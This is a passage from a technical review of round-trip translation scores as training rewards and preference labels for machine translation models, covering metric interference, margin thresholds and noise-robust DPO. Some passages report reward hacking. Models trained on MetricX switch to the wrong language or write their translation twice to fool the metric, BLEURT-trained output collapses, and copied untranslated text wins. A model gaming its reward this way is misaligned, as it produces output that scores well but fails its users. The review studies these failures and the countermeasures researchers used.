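| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.38 | 48.96 | 46.25 | 47.61 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 45.36 | 39.79 | 41.62 | 43.97 |
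| Russian | 48.80 | 53.31 | 51.70 | 51.63 | 52.79 |
| Average, 600M | 33.46 | 36.18 | 34.34 | 35.15 | 36.49 |
| Average, 1.3B | 35.47 | 38.38 | 37.48 | 37.17 | 38.18 |

(Attia and Fikri print starting averages of 34.91 and 37.56, but their results for the six languages average to the lower figures shown here.)

Round trips with GRPO gained about 3 points on average with the smaller model and 2.7 with the larger. They roughly tied with back-translation, which is a good result for a method that used no text in the low-resource languages. In the smaller model, they did best on the three languages where NLLB was weakest. But Russian gained 4 points, almost as much as Dyula, although NLLB already translated it far better, so part of the improvement may come from adapting to the style of the test material.

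The reward depends only on the back-translated English, so the model could in principle have turned its Wolof into a code that only it could decode. To check for this, Attia and Fikri scored the translations with Goldfish, a family of monolingual language models. The average log-probability rose by 1.09 for Dyula and by 0.14 to 0.27 for four other languages, and fell by 0.04 for Bhojpuri. These results make such a code unlikely, though the gains outside Dyula are too small to be strong evidence of better fluency. COMET rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for Russian, the only language for which they considered it reliable. Some individual translations improved a lot. Given a sentence about rheumatic illnesses, the untrained 1.3B model repeated one Wolof phrase over and over, while the trained version produced a recognisable translation.

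Attia and Fikri then varied the reward across six combinations of language and model size. Rewarding BLEU alone raised the chrF++ of the translations by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 2.41 for an equal mix of BLEU and chrF++ and 2.47 for chrF++ alone. They attribute BLEU's weaker result to sparse matches. If no reconstruction in a group shares a four-word sequence with the original, uncorrected BLEU gives all of them zero, and the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

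The 0.06-point gap between the mix and chrF++ alone is too small to matter. Even BLEU's larger deficit needs some caution, because the evaluation used the same metric as the winning reward. This overlap matters less because the reward scored English text and the evaluation scored the other languages, but what the model learned from the reward could still affect its output in those languages. For example, chrF++ favours recall, so training on it may encourage longer sentences in both directions.

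Attia and Fikri got much worse results when they used BLEURT as the reward. They trained the 600M model on Central Aymara, scoring the back-translated English against the original. The BLEURT score rose quickly, while the chrF++ of the translations into Aymara collapsed. They tested only one language and the smaller model, but *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) had already reported that models trained to maximise BLEURT can produce absurd text with high scores.

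One explanation is that the two metrics give their highest scores to different outputs. The translation model can get a perfect chrF++ score only by returning essentially the original sentence. BLEURT is a neural network whose scores are meaningful mainly for text that resembles the rated translations it learned from. Reinforcement learning can move the translation model towards very different text, where a high BLEURT score may mean nothing. A cruder metric that gives its highest score to the right output can therefore be the safer reward, even if it ranks ordinary translations less accurately.

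### Why make the return trip at all?

Quality estimation uses a trained model to compare a translation directly with its source, without a reference. It avoids the extra computation of translating back and the backward model's mistakes, so round trips are worth using only if they have some advantage that quality estimation lacks.

For well-resourced languages, the direct method works well. Uhlig, Wübker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, built preference pairs with CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference. They started from a 500-million-parameter model that translates English into 30 languages:

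1. Take 8,000 English sentences and assign each to German, Spanish, Russian, Hindi or Chinese.
2. Sample 64 translations of each sentence and add the one the model produces when it always picks the likeliest next word. This gives 520,000 translations.
3. Score every translation against its source with CometKiwi.
4. Mark the best one as chosen, and as rejected a random one that scores more than 0.005 lower.
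5. Train with DPO for eight passes, then repeat with fresh sentences and new samples, for five rounds in total.

On the FLORES+ test set, average BLEU across all 30 languages rose from 34.19 to 35.31, and BLEURT rose in every language. The 25 languages left out of the preference training gained as much as the five included in it. In Latvian, for instance, the model got better at spelling foreign names, which the preference pairs could not have taught it. Uhlig and colleagues infer that the training brought out knowledge the model already had. A human evaluation also found fewer errors. Translating all 520,000 translations back into the source language would have at least doubled the number of generations per round.

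As a reward for reinforcement learning, quality estimation is easier to exploit. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, using MetricX scores as the only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 per cent. MetricX gives high scores to good translations into the wrong language, and a perfect score to a copy of the source. MetricX can also work with or without a reference, and a much smaller model learned to write its translation twice so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference.

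Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a language detector, which gives wrong-language output the lowest possible reward, and a word-alignment score, which checks that the words in the source and the translation correspond. With the detector alone, outputs averaged 79 tokens, against 62 for the human references. Adding word alignment reduced the average to 65. Human judges preferred the new model's translations from Azerbaijani to Portuguese in 42 per cent of cases and rated 34 per cent as ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the new model's translations in 51 per cent of cases and rated 39 per cent as ties.

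In August, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) published the latest large experiment of this kind, *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*. They trained models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters on 46 languages with GRPO. The reward was the average of XCOMET and CometKiwi, or zero if a detector found the wrong language. They kept only the 31,572 of 263,982 source sentences for which eight sampled translations received noticeably different rewards.

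After training, Han and colleagues averaged the new weights with the old ones to limit drift. On one test set, XCOMET rose by 2.75 points and CometKiwi by 2.44. On FLORES+, the gains were smaller, and spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts word fragments, fell by 1.21 points. Before the averaging, it had fallen by about 4.8 points, judging from their reported figures.

They consider the spBLEU loss less informative, because a single reference penalises valid alternative wording. This is a fair criticism, but their main evidence comes from the two metrics the training maximised. The 12-billion-parameter model beats Google Translate, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on those metrics, but on spBLEU it trails Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro and is roughly level with GPT-5. Human ratings could settle which ranking is right, but the evaluation used only automatic metrics.

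### Where direct scoring is unreliable

The case for round trips depends on languages that quality estimation handles badly. Adjovi and colleagues tested four language models on translation from English into Hausa (about 58 million speakers) and Fongbe (2.3 million). XLM-R's pre-training data includes Hausa but not Fongbe. On Fongbe, Qwen2.5-7B got the highest COMET score, 0.432, but came last on both chrF++ and BLEU, where it scored 0.53 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on BLEU and chrF++ but last on COMET. BERTScore rated all four systems within a narrow range, from 0.83 to 0.88.

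The reason may be that XLM-R barely distinguishes one Fongbe text from another. Different Fongbe texts had an average similarity of 0.996, while Adjovi and colleagues consider 0.5 to 0.7 healthy. But the average for Hausa was 0.995, and COMET still ranked the Hausa systems sensibly, so high similarity can't be the whole explanation.

Native speakers rated 50 sentences per language from three of the systems. They rated Gemini best for Fongbe, matching BLEU and chrF++, but gave it only 2.2 out of 5. For Hausa, they preferred GPT-4o mini, while every automatic metric ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first. Three systems are too few to support general conclusions about any metric, and some of the Fongbe references were in Chinese or unreadable, but COMET's top ranking for Qwen is still hard to defend.

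Asking a large language model to score the translation doesn't solve the problem. Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Struggle* that prompted language models did worse on low-resource languages than smaller models trained for quality estimation. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) notes that the strong results for language models are largely confined to high-resource languages. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that robustness across languages was still a major challenge at the 2025 machine translation conference.

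A round trip still needs a backward model that can translate from Fongbe, but translation models cover more languages than trained metrics do. NLLB covers about 200 languages, including Fongbe and Wolof, whereas XLM-R was trained on 100, and the three years of conference ratings that Tan and Monz used cover only 39 language pairs. Round trips are most useful for languages that have a usable translator into English but no reliable metric. For German or Chinese, direct scoring takes less compute and is better supported by evidence.

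### Why a second metric has to check the first

The metric used to select the training data will exaggerate the model's improvement. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for this problem, which arises from tuning and evaluating a model with the same metric or related ones.

Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error, $m_1 = q + e_1$. Picking the highest-scoring translations selects for good quality and also for lucky errors. Now take a second metric, $m_2 = q + e_2$, whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with the first metric's. If quality and both errors follow bell curves of equal width, and the errors are unrelated to quality, then a rise of $\Delta$ in the first score goes with these expected rises in true quality and in the second score:

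$$\Delta q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta m_2 = \tfrac{1+\rho}{2}\,\Delta$$

If the first metric rises by 4 points, true quality has risen by 2. A second metric whose errors are uncorrelated with the first's ($\rho = 0$) also rises by 2, but one with $\rho = 0.5$ rises by 3, which overstates the true gain by 50%. Most trained metrics use similar networks trained on similar ratings, so their errors are probably correlated.

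Pombal and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained the same small model on 80,000 English–Chinese examples from a pool of 10 million, choosing the examples either at random or with one of three quality estimation metrics:

| How they chose the data | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
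| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each trained metric gives its highest score to the model whose training data was selected using that metric. Filtering beats random selection on all three, so the improvement is probably real, but their scores can't establish which filter is best. The MetricX filter did slightly worse than random selection on chrF.

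The distortion was stronger when a metric was used to pick the final translation from 20 candidates. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. Translations whose chrF had not changed still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less. Pombal and colleagues expect weaker effects when a metric influences only training, as with preference pairs, but they did not test preference training.

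At the 2024 machine translation conference, a system that used COMET to pick its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the 2025 contest's automatic results may favour such systems, and says that the human ranking will replace them.

Evaluating with a metric from another family helps, but independence alone isn't enough. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking of the 2024 system against its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. XCOMET and MetricX each scored 0.82, no better than COMET's 0.83. chrF is much less closely related to COMET, so its errors should overlap less, but it scored only 0.60 because it evaluates good systems poorly. Their own correction, which uses several other metrics to predict the score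 COMET would have given, also reached 0.83 and did slightly better among the strongest systems.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a more thorough check. It selects translations with one version of CometKiwi and excludes that version from the evaluation, which uses BLEU, chrF++, three trained metrics and, for English to Japanese, human raters. Uhlig and colleagues' results hold up reasonably well by this standard. The COMET gains add little evidence, since COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, but BLEU scores and human ratings also improved.

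Interference can affect the choice of settings as well as the final score. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.88 to 19.71, but the MetricX score, which was part of the reward, got steadily worse over most of the range. If they had chosen the weight by MetricX, they would have left word alignment out. They relied on spBLEU instead, partly because it doesn't depend on a neural network's knowledge of each language.

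When chrF++ is the reward, a trained metric should check the translations. Attia and Fikri could do this only for Russian. No trained metric is reliable for Wolof or Dyula, so an independent check of those translations still needs a bilingual reader.

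## How do margin thresholds filter noisy pairs, and what do they miss?

A margin threshold drops every pair whose round-trip scores are too close together, because random error alone may have put one candidate ahead.

### How often a small gap is wrong

Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors are independent of one another:

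$$s_A = q_A + e_A, \qquad s_B = q_B + e_B$$

The observed gap $d = s_A - s_B$ then differs from the true gap by $e_A - e_B$, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If all true gaps were equally likely to begin with (a flat prior), the chance that the lower-scoring candidate is really the better one is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the label is wrong about 24 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.03, 12 per cent at 0.05 and 1 per cent at 0.10. At a gap of 0.005 the figure is 45 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin.

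In the train example, candidates A and B scored 0.91 and 0.88, so a label that prefers A has about a one in four chance of being wrong. A and C are 0.36 apart, and for that gap the formula puts the chance of a wrong label far below one in a trillion. The real chance is higher, because backward models occasionally garble a whole sentence and a bell curve doesn't account for that, but ordinary variation in wording can't explain a gap that large.

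A developer can estimate $\sigma$ by translating one candidate back several times and measuring how much the scores vary. At a gap of 0.03, averaging five reconstructions of each candidate lowers the chance of a wrong label from 24 to 6 per cent. The estimate misses any error that repeats in every back-translation.

The flat prior understates the chance of a wrong label. Candidates that one model produces for one sentence tend to be of similar quality, so a large observed gap is often a small true gap enlarged by error. If true quality also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance of a wrong label rises to 31 per cent at a gap of 0.03, 20 per cent at 0.05 and 5 per cent at 0.10.

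Labels on close pairs are also harder to predict in practice. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs is labelled as better, and tested it on 19,767 unseen pairs of literary translations. The model matched about 68 per cent of the labels when the two translations' scores were less than 0.5 points apart and 96.2 per cent when they were at least 3 points apart. It matched 72.5 per cent overall, so most of the pairs must have been fairly close. These results fit the noise model but don't prove it, since a label on a close pair may be correct but depend on something subtle.

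### Gaps, ceilings and knees

The term "threshold" refers to three different filters. A minimum gap drops a pair if the two candidates' scores are too close. A ceiling on the rejected output drops a pair if that output's score is too good, regardless of the other candidate's score. A knee cut-off is a ceiling or floor that an algorithm places where the curve of scores bends.

A ceiling makes sense in source recovery. The chosen text there is the original sentence, which would match itself perfectly, so a ceiling on the student's score has the same effect as a minimum gap. With ranked candidates the two filters behave differently. Some developers also set a floor on the chosen output. For their caption pairs, Bahng and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.005 and a preferred caption with a round-trip score of at least 0.7. The table applies each filter to two pairs from the train example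 and two invented ones:

| Pair | Scores | Minimum gap of 0.05 | Rejected at most 0.72 | Chosen at least 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.91 and 0.88 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| A over C | 0.91 and 0.55 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| An excellent translation over a decent one | 0.97 and 0.80 | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| One bad translation over another | 0.57 and 0.55 | Drop | Keep | Drop |

The last row shows the danger of filtering ranked candidates with only a ceiling. Both translations are poor and their order is close to random, yet the pair still passes.

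Ghassabi and colleagues placed their ceiling at a knee, a COMET score of 0.7233. They cite the Kneedle method, which Satopa, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Finding a “Kneedle” in a Haystack*, devised to locate by calculation the bend that a person would pick out by eye. For a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, it works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve through the points.
2. Rescale both axes so that they run from 0 to 1.
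3. Subtract $x$ from $y$ at each point, which gives the curve's height above the straight line between its ends.
4. Take the point where this height peaks as the candidate knee.
5. Accept the candidate if the height then falls by more than $S$ times the average spacing between points.

Suppose the curve $y = 5 - 1/(x + 0.1)$ is sampled at ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. After rescaling, the heights at $x$ = 0.11, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44 are 0.47, 0.54, 0.51 and 0.45, so the candidate knee is at 0.22. With $S = 1$, the height must fall by 0.11, which happens by $x$ = 0.56, and the method accepts the knee. With $S = 5$, it would have to fall by 0.56, more than its entire height, so the method finds no knee. The automatic cut-off therefore still depends on a setting that somebody chose, and kneed's *Parameter Examples*, part of the documentation for a Python version of the method, describes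 the knee as tunable through $S$.

A more basic objection is that the bend describes how the scores are spread out, which need not reflect how reliable the labels are. A set of perfectly labelled pairs also has a bend, and a stronger student would move it without changing how reliable any label is.

### The thresholds developers choose

In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) used a minimum score gap to build training data for English-to-Slovene translation. Two 9-billion-parameter models, GaMS and EuroLLM, translated the same Wikipedia and news articles. CometKiwi scored both translations against the English source, without a round trip. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.05, so that noise in the metric would not be mistaken for a preference.

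The training set of roughly 35,000 pairs was built from about 107,000 pairs of translations. CometKiwi labelled only 55 per cent of the set, or about 19,000 pairs, and simple rules labelled the rest. Under these rules, a Slovene translation was preferred to one in a different language, and a complete translation to one shorter than half the source text. In another fifth of the set, the rejected translation was a copy of a good one with an unwanted opening added, such as "Slovene translation:".

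After DPO training on these pairs, the share of Wikipedia articles that GaMS cut short or put into the wrong language fell from 13 to 0.8 per cent. On articles without such faults, its average COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735. On a public benchmark of single sentences, chrF rose only from 59.3 to 59.7. The rules probably account for most of the drop in faults, and the COMET gain may overstate the improvement because a COMET model was also used to select the pairs. Vajda and colleagues did not train on unfiltered pairs or try another threshold, so their experiment can't show whether 0.05 was a good choice, or whether the threshold helped at all.

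Other developers have set very different thresholds on similar metrics. Uhlig and colleagues required a CometKiwi gap of only 0.005, a tenth of the Slovene threshold, but their chosen translation was the best of 65, so it would usually have beaten a random alternative by much more. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) describes pairs of translations that branch at a single token, with a CometKiwi gap between 0.04 and 0.4.

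Human ratings need thresholds too. To turn ratings into training pairs for their metric, ReMedy, Tan and Monz required a gap of 25 points on the 100-point scale used by crowd workers, but only 0.1 on the 25-point scale that professionals use to record errors. They regard crowd ratings less than 25 points apart as equivalent, whereas professional annotation is fine-grained enough for a punctuation error to count. In the noise model, a cut-off of 25 points leaves a 5 per cent chance of a wrong label if each rating has a random error of about 11 points.

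The professional threshold looks low by comparison. A single punctuation mark is enough to create a pair, even if a second annotator would have missed it, and Tan and Monz cite weak agreement between professional annotators.

They also built the size of the rating gap into the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - m\big), \qquad m = h^+ - h^-$$

Here $r$ is the metric's score for a translation and $h$ is the human rating. The larger the difference in human ratings, the further apart the metric's two scores must be to reach the same loss. Adding this term to the 2-billion-parameter version raised sentence-level accuracy from 54.9 to 55.2 per cent but lowered system-level accuracy from 90.9 to 89.8 per cent, so using the size of the rating gap helped modestly at best.

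### What filtering costs

Every threshold also removes correct labels. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 random pairs in which true quality and random error both have a standard deviation of 0.03. The noise model then gives:

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 0.03 | 6,170 | 950 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 4,050 | 410 | 10% |
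| 0.10 | 960 | 23 | 2% |

A threshold of 0.05 removes about 2,100 wrong labels and 3,900 correct ones. Raising it to 0.10 leaves hardly any wrong labels, but the developer needs ten times as many translations to fill a dataset of the same size.

The lost pairs also differ in kind from the ones that remain. A competent model can already distinguish missing a train from catching it, and may learn little from A over C. It could still learn to choose between two acceptable phrasings, but such pairs have small gaps. Vajda and colleagues suggest a curriculum in which the model trains on obvious differences first and subtle ones later. This would keep the near-misses but would not correct their labels.

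A fixed threshold also filters less effectively as candidates become more alike, because more of the pairs that clear it do so by chance. If the spread in true quality halves to 0.015 while the error stays at 0.03, the share of wrong labels among pairs that clear a threshold of 0.05 rises from 10 to 22 per cent.

Picking the best and worst of a large group has a similar effect. Sixteen translations of equal quality would still receive different scores, and with an error of 0.03 the highest and lowest would differ by 0.106 on average. That gap exceeds the strictest threshold in the table, even though neither translation is better. The average gap would be 0.085 with eight equal candidates and 0.062 with four. A threshold that suits random pairs is therefore too low for best-against-worst pairs. The threshold for those pairs should rise with the number of candidates.

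Bahng and colleagues tested their filter by training one reward model on filtered caption pairs and another on unfiltered ones. Filtering raised accuracy from 57.28 to 58.02 per cent on a benchmark for detailed captions and from 51.92 to 53.49 per cent on one for generated images. Cutting the training data from 7,600 images to 1,000 had a far larger effect, lowering the two figures by 5.2 and 9.1 points. Filtering helped more when the reward model picked the best of many outputs, perhaps because a larger pool contains more outputs that an unreliable model would overrate.

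The experiment is only a rough test of the margin. The filter also removed duplicate captions and enforced the floor of 0.7, and Bahng and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The margin of 0.005 is also so small that it may have removed little more than ties.

### How good should the two outputs be?

Filtering by a minimum gap assumes that a larger gap is better, or at least no worse. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* that a gap can be too wide. They used Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO that drops the frozen reference model and adds a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen output. Their model, ALMA-13B, produced 50 candidates for each source sentence, and a version of XCOMET that needs no reference translation scored them.

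They built nine datasets from these candidates, each with a different average quality. The chosen translation was always at least as good as the model's normal output, and the rejected one was never better. The untrained model scored about 89.9 on the test set, and the nine trained models scored between 90.4 and 91.3. The best result came from chosen translations at about 105 per cent of the model's normal quality and rejected ones at about 90 per cent, or roughly 0.95 and 0.81 if the normal output scores 0.90.

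Results were worse when the chosen translation was too weak, when the rejected one was very good or very bad, and when the gap between the two was too wide. But all nine datasets improved the model, and the selection metric was also the test metric, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They also come from a 2023 model trained with a different loss.

Later work supports the general pattern. Xiao and colleagues found that chatbot training worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean. With the rejected answer near that level, results kept improving as the chosen answer got better. Pairs with small gaps gave poor results. Some translation researchers now set both a minimum and a maximum gap. *MT-RewardTree* uses pairs with gaps from 0.04 to 0.4. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) requires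 a gap of 0.2 to 10 points, and both translations must score above 30 and be 6 to 100 words long. These numbers suggest that the scores run to 100. If so, the minimum gap removes little beyond ties, and the other conditions do most of the filtering.

*CRPO* (2025) also uses the model's confidence to select pairs. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen output. The rejected output must be one to which the model assigns a higher or nearly equal probability. Among the pairs that qualify, *CRPO* picks the one with the highest combined score for confidence and reward. Such pairs concentrate on mistakes the model is likely to make, which is sensible if the labels are right.

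The same rule could do harm with round-trip labels. A correct and natural translation often has a high probability, and it may get a lower round-trip score only because the backward model mistranslated one word. The rule would then favour that translation as the rejected output, and DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs whose labels contradict its current ranking.

### Bias passes through the filter

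The noise model assumes that errors differ at random from one candidate to the next, but some errors are systematic. Suppose the forward model leaves the train sentence in English, producing a fourth candidate, D. The backward model returns D unchanged, so D scores 1.00, beating A by 0.09 and B by 0.12. A threshold of 0.05 drops the pair A over B, where a wrong label would have done little damage, but keeps the pair D over A.

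Averaging doesn't help either, because D comes back unchanged every time. An upper limit of 0.4 on the gap would remove the pair in which D beats C, where the gap is 0.45, but keep the two pairs in which D beats a good translation.

A strict threshold can even concentrate such errors. Suppose that in 200 of the 10,000 pairs an untranslated copy beats a real translation by more than 0.10, while the other 9,800 follow the noise model:

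| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Pairs won by a copy | All wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2% | 27% |
| 0.03 | 6,250 | 3% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 4,170 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 1,140 | 18% | 20% |

Raising the threshold improves the data up to 0.05. At 0.10 the share of wrong labels rises again, because the filter has removed most of the ordinary pairs but none of the copies. The remaining errors are also worse than the ones it removed. Before filtering, most of the wrong labels were random in direction and would partly have cancelled out. At 0.10, about nine in ten of them train the model to leave text untranslated.

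Rules aimed at a known fault work better here than any margin. A language detector like the one Vajda and colleagues used would catch D at once and let the developer store the pair correctly, with the copy as the rejected output. But someone has to know about the fault beforehand.

### Keeping the noisy pairs

The alternative to filtering is to keep every pair and change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from the effect of noise on ordinary DPO. Let $u$ be the value inside $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the model has come to prefer one output over the other. If a share $p$ of labels favours that output, the loss is lowest at

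$$u^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If reliable judges would prefer one translation in a pair 95 per cent of the time, the best value of $u$ is 2.94. If a random 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the share falls to 77 per cent and the best value to 1.21. Random flips weaken the preference but can't reverse it if they affect fewer than half the labels. A bias can reverse the preference on the pairs it affects, because most of the labels on those pairs may be wrong.

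Two simple corrections use an estimate $\varepsilon$ of the share of flipped labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the labels, treating each one as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

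In the example, smoothing makes the model even less confident and lowers the best value of $u$ to 0.67. The rDPO loss restores it to 2.94 if the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is correct.

Qu and colleagues propose a method that needs no such estimate. A small network weights each pair based on how the language model currently rates the two outputs. To train this network without clean labels, they paraphrase the prompt by translating it from English into Chinese and back, then adjust the weights so that the language model prefers the same answer for both versions of the prompt. They use the round trip only to reword the prompt, not to score anything. They don't reword the answers, because that could change which one is better.

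They tested the losses on Llama-2-7B with two sets of human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for chatbot dialogue, after flipping 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels at random. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. These are the percentages of wins, with ties counted separately:

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
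|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| rDPO | 45.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4 | 60.9 | 49.6 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 39.9 |
| Learned weights | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 40.6 |

Dr.DPO applies distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to tolerate differences between the training data and the true distribution. Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO, winning 14 per cent of comparisons and losing 36 per cent on summaries with 20 per cent noise. The learned weights did best in most settings, but their lead over Dr.DPO was sometimes tiny. A fixed weight of $\sigma(u)$, which needs no extra network, matched the learned weights on summaries at 30 per cent noise, with 61.5 per cent wins, but fell well behind at 40 per cent noise.

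The weights show that the method stops working when the network can barely distinguish correct pairs from flipped ones. On summaries with 20 per cent noise, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40 per cent noise, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

Unlike these flipped labels, each round-trip label comes with a score gap that indicates how likely it is to be wrong. A developer could weight each pair by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ taken from the noise model. With $\sigma = 0.03$, a pair with a gap of 0.005 would count for 9 per cent of a fully reliable one, a gap of 0.03 for 52 per cent, 0.05 for 76 per cent and 0.10 for 98 per cent. This replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one and keeps the near-misses at a lower weight. It would also give candidate D's win over A a weight of about 97 per cent.

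Learned weights may also fail on D. Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their experiments provide little evidence about systematic errors. A model that has learned to prefer untranslated English will probably prefer it for the paraphrased prompt too, and the consistency check would not detect the error.

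## How do round-trip labels compare with human labels?

Thresholds and weights are based only on the scores, so checking how often round-trip labels match people's choices requires human judgements of the same outputs. In the most direct comparison, which used pictures and captions, round-trip labels agreed with existing preference data in 54.5 to 61.2 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Models trained on those labels mostly did better than the labels did. In translation, researchers have argued for twenty years about whether round-trip scores track human judgements at all.

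### The dispute in translation

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested round trips as ordinary users of free online translators use them. Round trips were a poor predictor of both a translation system's overall quality and how well a given text would translate. A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, combined several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, but round trips still failed as a measure of quality.

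In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) attribute the early failures to copying. When a statistical system of that period could not translate a word, it often copied it unchanged, so the original word reappeared after the round trip. Neural systems copy much less, and Skorobogat and colleagues cite Moon and colleagues (2020) and Zhuo and colleagues (2023) in support of using round trips to evaluate them. However, a model can still learn to copy if training rewards it.

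The metrics have also changed since 2005, when most of them counted matching words. Metrics that compare meaning usually agree better with human judgments. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET agreed best with human rankings of translations between Spanish and Esperanto, although neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto. chrF++ agreed less well, and BLEU was close to random for translations into Esperanto.

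Skorobogat and colleagues compared round-trip scores with ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each model translated English texts into seven languages and back. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the two English versions and deducted 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 25 for each critical error. A model's score was the share of texts that kept at least 80 points. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the LMArena ratings.

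That figure comes from only six models, or really three, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. For six items, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A value of 0.94 means that $\sum d^2 = 2$, so the rankings are identical except that two neighbours have swapped places. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings match that well or better, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But one more swap would have lowered the figure to 0.89, and LMArena voters judge chatbot answers in general, not translations in particular.

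To test the old objections, Skorobogat and colleagues wrote 60 texts with difficulties such as idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of register. The models ranked in much the same order on these as on the main benchmark. This is limited evidence against the objections, because both rankings come from round-trip scores and could share the same faults. Skorobogat and colleagues also inspected translations by hand. They found that when an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often carried the problem back into English instead of repairing it, apparently because the models were following the instruction to translate faithfully. If this holds generally, a strong backward model hides fewer errors than we would expect from the garbled fox sentence, but the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

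*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three small AI models rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists then rated 300 of the round trips. The average AI rating correlated with the average human rating at 0.78, and the correlation was the same for low-resource languages alone. Without averaging, the correlation between a single AI judge and a single linguist was lower, at about 0.65, compared with 0.71 between two linguists.

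The linguists saw only the original English text and its reconstruction, though, not the translation. So the result supports using an AI model to compare the two, but it is not evidence that a high score means a good translation. The judges and linguists also had a written note on what each difficult sentence had to convey, which an ordinary preference pipeline would not have.

### Ranking systems and labelling pairs

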